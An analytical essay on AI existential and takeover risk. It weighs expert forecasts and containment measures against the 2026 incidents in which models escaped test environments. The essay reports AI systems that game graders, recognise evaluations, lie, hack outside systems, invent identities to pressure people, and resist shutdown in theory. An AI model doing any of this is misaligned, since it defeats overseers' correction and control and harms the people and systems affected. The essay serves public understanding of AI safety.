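On 9 November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

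### Extinction, takeover and smaller disasters

An AI takeover would not have to kill everyone. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die", either during the takeover or soon afterwards if people could no longer keep their environment habitable. He said that even if everybody survived, human self-determination would be over. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, he had earlier put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, in a 2023 blog post.

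A disaster that leaves people in charge isn't an existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton also expects a disaster of this kind, which he calls an AI "Chernobyl", according to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant killed people and forced a city to evacuate, but governments could still clean up and change how they ran reactors.

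People arguing in public often don't separate these claims. If Huang was denying only extinction, he and Christiano could both be right. A Chernobyl-scale AI disaster wouldn't prove Huang wrong either, although it would make "complete nonsense" sound foolish.

### Systems more capable than people

The argument for existential risk begins with the goals of the leading AI companies. They are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, and eventually superintelligence, or AI far better than people at almost everything. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who did research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as writing that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Self-improving AI would do the research that produces the next, stronger AI, and this could make progress much faster.

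A week after his first lecture, Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers didn't slow down. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. One reason for his estimate, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, was that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

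Those results show that AI can already do reasoning that defeated specialists. Superintelligence is an extrapolation from them, and the best objection is that success at this kind of work may not carry over to other kinds. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can try many ideas and keep the ones that pass, but nothing comparable can check whether a research question was worth asking. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

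This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a year, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will ever arrive. Some AI research also has easily measured results, such as whether a change makes a model train faster.

### Training for the score

Developers train very capable systems, often by reinforcement learning, because they can't write the right aims into them directly. The system attempts a task many times, and a person, a program or another AI model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores only approximate what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano worries that training rewards high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

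Here is how that can happen. A company trains an AI agent to write programs, and its grader runs 20 automatic tests on each one. An honest attempt at a working program passes half the time. But the agent can also cheat, by writing a program that recognises the 20 test inputs and returns stored answers. That program always passes and is useless to a customer. At first only one attempt in 50 is a cheat. Suppose each round of training makes each method more common in proportion to how often it passes. Cheating passes twice as often, so the ratio of cheats to honest attempts doubles every round:

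| Rounds of training | Attempts that cheat | Score the company sees | Programs that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 51% | 49% |
| 3 | 14% | 57% | 43% |
| 6 | 57% | 78% | 22% |
| 9 | 91% | 96% | 4% |

The company's score nearly doubles while its product becomes almost worthless. Nobody told the agent to cheat, and it doesn't have to wish the company harm to do so.

The company could stop the cheating in this example by improving its grader. If the grader caught 60% of the cheats, only 40% would pass, honest attempts would succeed more often than that, and cheating would die out. In general, cheating spreads when cheats get past the grader more often than honest attempts succeed. But on a task so hard that honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, the grader would have to catch more than 95% of the cheats, and people find it hardest to check work they couldn't do themselves.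 According to Patel's summary of the podcast, better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

This is the best-supported step in the argument, because the same thing happens in software far simpler than a frontier model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that scored well in its developer's checks but then did badly in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected.

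The sepsis tool also illustrates the critics' argument that bad aims lead to catastrophe only if people fail to find and correct them in time. Its failure was serious, but people discovered it by using the tool and comparing its predictions with what happened to patients.

### Why a system might resist correction

Hinton attributes the risk to the way an AI system breaks a goal into smaller ones. In September 2026 he said that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more money and more computers, and if nobody switches it off or gives it a different goal.

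Some researchers have tried to prove this mathematically. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described their work in a 2022 talk, published as *video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*. The researchers treat power as the number of options a situation leaves open. For example, a system might be able to bring about ten outcomes, one by letting its developers switch it off and the other nine only by staying on. If its training were equally likely to make it prefer any of the ten, then in nine cases out of ten it would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

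The argument's weakness is its assumption that goals are equally likely. Developers don't choose a system's goals at random, and they can train it specifically to accept correction. One reader of the talk asked whether people who praise the theorems know which environments they apply to, and suspected that very few do. So the theorems give developers a reason to be careful about the goals they train into a system, but they can't be used to estimate how often that training will fail.

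Developers might not notice a miss, because AI systems can recognise tests. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's remark that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. That makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that a system is safe. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous aims. If a dangerous model would fail their test nine times out of ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would recognise the test and pass nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

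Researchers have also observed behaviour that looks like deception. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying "We're catching our AIs lying" even though their instructions didn't call for it. Together with the escapes from test environments earlier in 2026, this shows that current systems sometimes use methods their developers would forbid. The biggest extrapolation in the argument is from such behaviour to a lasting aim that a system would defend against correction, which none of this evidence shows.

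Critics think the language of the debate hides this gap. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the words people use for these systems distort how people understand them and misdirect public concern, and describes the worry as a "panic over rogue synthetic minds". The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick takes alignment seriously, and in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) he repeats his 2024 view that a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from "sci-fi-style malignant agency".

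But the argument doesn't require malice. Companies increasingly give AI agents tasks that last for days. An agent that has learned to remove obstacles to a long task could treat its supervisors as an obstacle, and it would only need to keep its aim until the task ended.

### Too little time to check

A careful developer could take years to test a system before building a stronger one, but Coxon complains that the companies don't feel able to. According to Fortune, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. The 1,300 lab employees whose letter Klein put to Huang described the same pressure.

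Christiano adds that once a lab has a dangerous model, it may be too late to slow down, because a rival could steal the model and carry on. Constantin reported that Christiano said on Patel's podcast that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. If amateurs can do that, a foreign intelligence service presumably can too.

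The best objection is that customers and regulators punish recklessness. In 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors later abandoned the business while Waymo, its more cautious competitor, expanded. AI companies also sometimes hold back. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and both companies paused some evaluations after their models escaped.

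Competition has therefore shortened the checking but not ended it. The Cruise example is only partly reassuring, because almost everyone survived the accident that people learned from.

### Beating the people who try to stop it

In the last step, an AI system with the wrong aims defeats every attempt to stop it. Christiano said in Toronto that, as part of this, it could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". Gibbs reported him as saying that if a government then tried to shut it down, a person on the street might not know whether the culprit was an AI system, a technology company or the government itself. Hinton has mentioned cyberattacks and a deadly virus designed by AI as ways a disaster could happen.

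Nobody has observed anything like this. AI systems have broken into computers and persuaded people to change their minds, but none has tried to defeat a government. Butterick accepts that agents can hack their way out of a container, which has already happened, but he thinks stories about an AI-made supervirus express fear and lead to no realistic policy.

The stronger objection is that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI power. A plan for a virus is harmless until somebody makes the virus in a laboratory, and experiments fail for reasons that can't be worked out by thinking alone. Defenders will have AI too. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that however quickly AI helps to discover drugs, they will take years to reach patients because clinical trials are slow.

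This protects people less than it might seem, because trials are slow largely due to safety rules, which a system trying to do harm would have no reason to follow. Only physical obstacles and determined opponents would slow it down. Christiano also thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it. The most important disagreement between people who fear extinction and those who don't is probably about how quickly such a system could use its abilities to take control of the physical world.

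### How strongly they believe it

| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Not specified | About 10% |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10–20% |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
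| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Three years | "something like a coin flip" |

Hinton gave his 10% estimate on the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September. He said that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody really knows how to produce a sensible estimate. He added that it would be silly to say 1%. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, and now thinks it may be ten years or less.

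In October he answered Huang's attack on his record, telling the Guardian that he was not predicting anything, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, according to 林. He said you wouldn't get in a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

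The car comparison is a good reason to take a 10% risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10%. Hinton has attached similar figures to quite different outcomes. In a session summarised in dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, and said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". By Dina's account, Klein put the 10% to Huang as the chance of "societal destruction". Extinction has to be less likely than a broader category that includes it, so the figures are better evidence of how worried Hinton is than of the size of the risk.

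Christiano is more worried and more specific. A coin flip over three years corresponds to a risk of about 21% a year, if the risk is the same each year:

1 − (1 − 0.21)³ ≈ 0.5

That fits his other figures. His 10% estimate for the coming year takes into account that developers or governments may slow AI development, and he said the risk would be "significantly more" if it continued at full speed.

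He also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most people in the room would die. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", goes further, because AI could be the most likely cause of death with a probability well below half. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada and causes about a quarter of deaths.

Coxon's estimate is close to Hinton's, but his more important claim is that executives and senior researchers who choose their words carefully in public had expressed fear to him in private. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) also reported that some experts inside the labs privately put the risk of human extinction within a decade at 10% or more.

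Private fear is hard to explain as marketing, so it counts against Huang's suspicion that the warnings exist to sell something. It is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous. People who already worried about AI were more likely to join a company like Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to put more emphasis on safety. Colleagues who talk every day also influence each other's opinions.

#### Yudkowsky and Soares

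Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think the people in the table are too optimistic. They argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like current methods, every human being will die. They don't predict when this would happen, and they want governments to prevent it with an international ban.

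They say that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so the systems get goals that nobody chose. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. People ended up with a taste for sugar and sex, and then invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. A superintelligent system might likewise pursue something only loosely related to its training. They argue that most goals it could have would lead it to use the planet's energy and materials for other purposes, and that people would die as a result.

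They also think developers will get only one try. A lab can correct a weak system after it fails, but its methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat everybody, because nobody will be able to correct that system after a failure.

Both arguments have good replies. Unlike evolution, developers can do something like inspecting a brain and retraining it, and they start from models trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The second argument is weaker if AI improves gradually, as Huang expects.

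Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the first system able to win will still differ from every earlier one in the way that matters most. That seems right, and it earns their argument a place in the debate, but it doesn't justify near certainty. After someone builds a superintelligence, four things must still happen: it has the wrong aims, it resists correction, people check it too little, and it defeats everyone who tries to stop it. If each had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%. To reach 96%, each would need to be 99% likely. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the later steps are almost automatic once the aims are wrong, but then their case depends almost entirely on their confidence that superior intelligence guarantees victory.

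### Slower institutions and better defences

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree with neither Huang nor the people he calls doomers. In November 2026 they announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, and described their outlook with a two-axis chart. One axis shows how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society. The other shows how seriously they take bottlenecks, the slow human and organisational changes a technology needs before it has large effects.

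Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives among people who expect AI to have great power and ignore the bottlenecks. They also place some of the industry's fiercest critics there, because both the executives and these critics expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The opposite group treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among people who take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

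This is different from averaging 0% and 50%. In an earlier essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why they find it hard to imagine a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI automates its own research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The two camps disagree about how technology changes the world, so averaging their forecasts would produce a number that neither has a reason to believe.

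Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Huang on several points. They expect broad benefits from AI, and criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that efforts to keep such models out of the wrong hands will work, which is close to Huang's case for open models. They have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and Huang told Klein much the same.

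Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Huang about how to respond to the uncertainty. Huang went from calling predictions of doom "not grounded in science" to putting the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0%. Kapoor and colleagues want frequent tests of whether AI can improve itself, to give people an early warning if it can. Huang told Klein that the country already has plenty of laws, but they say that institutions need "serious reforms" to keep doing their job. They also treat alignment as "only one part" of a broad set of defences, and think the most neglected part is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

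Resilience includes repairing vulnerable software, keeping backup systems for hospitals and watching for new diseases. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI system with the wrong aims, and they still help when every earlier safeguard has failed. In the four-step chain that gave Hinton's 10%, each step had a 56% chance. If better defences halved the chance of the last step, the total would fall to about 5%, even without any progress on alignment.

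People who fear extinction reply that this view underestimates how different superintelligence would be. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may explain its readership but has no bearing on whether it is right. A stronger objection is that bottlenecks hold only while people run the institutions that create them. If companies and governments hand more of their decisions to AI to move faster, they'll remove some of the delays that Kapoor and colleagues are counting on.

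Resilience also works best against damage that people can survive and learn from. It would protect very well against an AI Chernobyl but only partly against a takeover, because a system that could outwit governments might also get around their defences, or wait to act until it could.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests of open-ended research regularly with better models, which should help to settle part of this. If expert reviewers start accepting the agents' papers, a major reason for doubting Christiano's timetable will be gone, and the case for a slower transition will rest almost entirely on the institutions.

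## Whether the evidence supports a zero probability

Huang told CBS in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030. Someone who really holds the probability at zero can't revise it in response to events, as they could if they put it at 1% or one in a million.

### What zero commits a person to

Statisticians use Bayes' theorem to describe how evidence should change a belief. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "AI will end humanity", and let E be some new evidence. P(H) is the probability a person gives H beforehand, known as the prior, and P(E | H) is how likely the evidence would be if H were true. After seeing the evidence, the person should believe H with probability:

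P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

If P(H) is exactly zero, the numerator is zero, and so is the answer, whatever E is. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

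Suppose researchers make a series of independent discoveries, each 100 times as likely if AI is going to end humanity as if it isn't. Here is what four people should believe after each one:

| Prior | After one discovery | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The person who began at one in a million was very confident that AI was safe, but still ends up at even odds. The person in the last row doesn't change their estimate at all.

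Huang probably doesn't belong in the last row. He told Klein that labs should close if they can't contain their experiments, which suggests that some discovery could change his mind. He was more likely rounding. But any probability below 0.5% rounds to 0%, and a 0.4% chance of human extinction would be an emergency. The AI labs avoid claiming 0%, as Dina pointed out. They publish risk estimates and capability thresholds, which are useful when the risk is uncertain.

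The 2030 deadline makes a rounded zero much easier to defend than the undated denial Huang gave Axios in July. A risk of 0.1% a year would come to about 0.4% over four years, which rounds to 0%, but 7% over the 74 years to 2100. Someone with that estimate could agree with what Huang told CBS and reject what he told Axios.

If the risk rises as AI gets stronger, the gap between the two claims is even wider, because the next four years would be the safest. The July claim covers systems that nobody has designed yet. If people are alive and well at the end of 2030, Huang's CBS prediction will have come true, but the July claim will be only slightly better supported than it is now.

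### Small chances of very large losses

The difference between zero and a small number matters because the possible loss is so large. About 8 billion people are alive. A 0.1% chance of killing all of them gives an expected loss of:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 deaths

An expected loss is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast. A 0.1% chance of extinction means that everybody dies in one case out of 1,000 and nobody dies in the rest. The average is still a reasonable guide to how much effort a danger deserves. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so the expected loss from a 0.1% chance of extinction is about equal to seven years of road deaths worldwide.

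*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are misplaced, as putting the probability of doom below 0.01%. In a population of 8 billion, even a 0.01% chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths.

This arithmetic works just as well for made-up numbers, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to use magic to kill everyone on Earth unless you give him your wallet. If you give his story one chance in a billion of being true, the expected loss is eight deaths, so by this calculation you should hand over the wallet. However small a probability you choose, he can raise the stakes enough to outweigh it, for example by threatening future generations as well.

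Invented numbers can also support the opposite policy. Someone against slowing AI down could reply that the delay has a 0.1% chance of depriving humanity of a vaccine against a plague that would kill everyone. That is also 8 million expected deaths, so the two sums cancel out. Huang's complaint that people are frightening the public with numbers from nowhere is strongest against calculations like these.

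The reply is that a danger needs some supporting evidence before it enters the calculation. Nobody has seen the mugger's magic work, but people have watched AI systems game their scores and break out of test environments, which are two of the early steps in the argument that AI could cause extinction. The probabilities in dispute are also far higher than one in a billion. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and hardly anyone considers that risk too small to guard against.

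AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its lead researcher's defence of the best-known survey of AI researchers, points out that governments can't avoid guessing how much harm a technology will do, because any decision to rush or regulate it already relies on a guess. A rough estimate that people can see and criticise is better than one hidden inside the decision.

The objection does limit how useful the arithmetic is. The arithmetic gives a good reason not to ignore a risk of 0.1%, and to pay for precautions that are cheap or useful anyway, such as the outside auditors Huang supports. But it is a poor way to choose between expensive policies, because the answer depends on whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.001%, and nobody can measure the difference.

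### What forecasters and AI researchers think

The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They gave one estimate for a scenario where progress is slow and AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and another for a scenario where AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

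That round didn't separate extinction from catastrophes that most people survive. The institute's 2022 tournament did, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. It had only about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters for these questions. Here are the median answers from both:

| Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
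| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Both extinction figures for 2030 round to 0%, so Huang's answer to CBS, taken as a rounded number, is close to what informed people thought in 2022, though they made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. The figures don't support his July claim in the same way. The chance the experts gave of extinction by 2100 is 150 times the chance they gave for 2030.

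The 2026 figures are less comforting even for the short term. If progress is rapid, the experts estimate a 1% chance that a disaster will kill at least 800 million people by 2030, which is again an expected 8 million deaths. They gave these estimates before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

#### The survey of AI researchers

The much larger sample that people usually cite is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. Researchers were still using its results in November 2026. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50, and got replies from 2,778. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. According to *Large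 language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, but the evidence that those who fear AI were more likely to reply is weak. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given these effects little or no thought, the median estimate was also 5%.

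Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links this kind of research to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has grown more concerned about AI. Critics told the magazine that the movement's interest in speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination. They may be right about priorities, but that doesn't affect whether the researchers answered honestly. AI Impacts says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then introduce bias to please its funders.

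Nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond think. But even an unrepresentative survey can count against a claim that experts see no danger. At least half of the 1,321 respondents, or about 660 published AI researchers, gave the danger a probability of 5% or higher.

A bigger problem is that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the 5% is for extinction alone. There are some signs that the share is low. A researcher could therefore have answered 5% and still agree with Huang that AI won't kill everyone.

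Small changes in wording also changed the answers. AI Impacts randomly gave other respondents a version that asked only about people failing to control AI, and their median answer was higher, at 10%. The narrower scenario can't be more likely than the broader one, since losing control is just one of the ways AI could bring about the same outcome.

### Whether the numbers are science

Huang is partly right that such forecasts are "not grounded in science". A careful survey is ordinary social science, but it measures opinion. AI Impacts treats its figures as rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

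The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a nearly identical question before the event began. People who go to a talk on AI and extinction are likely to be worried already.

People's estimates of the chance of extinction can also depend on the format in which they answer. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual form. AI Impacts doubts that the effect is common, because people who have thought a lot about AI give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of people who haven't.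 But estimates that did change this much with the format would be too unreliable to guide policy.

Experts also give very different answers about smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the panel judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count, so this is no evidence about extinction. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85%:

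1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 62% chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The panel also thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Together, these estimates imply only about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031. The two results are compatible only if the 18 risks overlap almost completely.

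Forecasters can earn some trust by getting smaller questions right. The same panel predicted that the cybercrime losses Americans report to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, or to $31 billion if it is rapid. Those predictions can soon be checked against the real figure, but nobody can score a forecast of extinction that way. The 2022 tournament instead rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, which encourages careful thought but also agreement.

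Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than human researchers gave. Kauk thinks the models were mostly repeating human writing, including published surveys, so their agreement may not be independent evidence, and someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may just get the same human estimates again.

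None of this makes 0% more scientific than 5%. AI hasn't ended humanity so far, but that record is too short to support a very low estimate by itself. The simplest formula for estimating risk from such a record is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of an event in the next year at 1 ÷ (n + 2) after n years without one. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, that comes to about 17%, which is absurdly high because the rule leaves out everything else we know. Still, getting down to 0.1% from the record alone would take nearly 1,000 uneventful years, and the record so far is of weaker systems than the ones people are worried about.

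Justifying a near-zero probability would therefore require an argument about what AI can't do, or about safeguards that can't fail. The events of 2026 test the safeguards.

### The control failures of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which Sam Altman called a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). In August the company announced that it had paused some AI development for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had done so over safety.

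A news report posted on Representative Ted Lieu's website describes incidents involving two other developers' models. A model that Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up its environment wrongly. Britain's AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project.

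OpenAI had a second failure after it tightened its controls. A research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI decided in October to cut off all internet access during frontier training. OpenAI described the whole system on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its strongest models now continually test the containment for weaknesses, and a model must pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds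 of an order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the company also monitors every internal use in which a model has tools.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the monitoring OpenAI announced in August would use about a fifth of the company's computing power. This is a serious response, since a company that was only putting on a show would have chosen something that used less.

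The measures have two limits that better engineering won't easily remove. The 35 seconds start when a person or system gives the order, so the time it takes to notice the problem adds to the delay. Cutting the connection protects the world only while a model is in training. Customers want agents that work on the live internet, so after release much more depends on monitoring and on how the model tends to behave.

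### Faults to fix or a growing problem

Huang thinks these failures are ordinary engineering faults. In October he said that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented all of them, and that AI is "completely in our control", according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*. He compared them to the early days of the web, when visiting a page could infect a computer. Browsers mostly solved this by isolating each page from the rest of the machine.

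Some of the evidence supports Huang. Meta's incident began with a mistake in the set-up, and people can learn to avoid such mistakes. OpenAI's remedies are also largely the ones he recommends. And he holds the industry to a stricter standard than Altman, who had suggested that people will need to put up with "some bad things happening" because they will do far more good than harm with AI. Huang told Nolan that he would accept no cybersecurity incidents.

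The browser comparison, though, leaves out that an AI agent, unlike a web page, can itself look for holes in the software that isolates it. Criminals still find holes in browsers after decades, and each new generation of AI agents is better at looking for them. Isolation that held one year may not hold against the next year's model.

OpenAI seems to take this second view of its own work. In the statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, it wrote that as models improve, the "risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow". During the September pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and aviation and nuclear power require them. OpenAI wants to build towards safety cases for AI but doubts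 that they can soon be as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted.

Monitoring may also get harder. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged in August that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives, The Next Web reported.

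The first escape does little to settle the argument, because both sides could have expected one. Suppose the chance of at least one escape in 2026 was 80% under Huang's view, since the labs were moving fast and their sandboxes were immature, and 95% under the opposing view. By Bayes' theorem, someone evenly divided between the two should move only from 50% to 54% in favour of the opposing view.

The September failure is more informative because it came after a round of repairs. If another lapse so soon had a 30% chance under Huang's view and a 60% chance under the other view, the same person should raise their confidence in the other view from 54% to about 70%. These likelihoods are only illustrative, and someone sympathetic to Huang could reasonably say that one round of repairs is rarely enough for any new technology.

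Neither view of the incidents implies that AI will end humanity. But the incidents show that containment can fail, so no one can justify a zero probability by assuming that containment always works.

Some future observations would favour one view over the other:

| What to look at | If these are faults that engineers can fix | If the problem grows with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escapes per million test runs | Fall, even as models get stronger | Rise with each new generation |
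| Causes of escapes | Mistakes in set-up and known bugs | Routes nobody had thought of, in environments that testers set up correctly |
| Behaviour after an escape | The model stops when it recognises a real system | The model carries on or hides what it has done |
| Bad habits that training has removed | Stay away in later models | Return in stronger models |
| Cost of monitoring | Settles at or below a fifth of computing power | Takes a growing share |

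The rate in the first row matters more than the number of escapes in the news. Suppose a lab runs 1 million tests in one year and four agents escape, then runs 10 million the next year and 12 escape. Reported escapes would triple, but the rate would fall from 4 per million to 1.2 per million. Huang would be right to call that progress, but people outside the labs could see it only if the labs published both the number of tests and the number of escapes.

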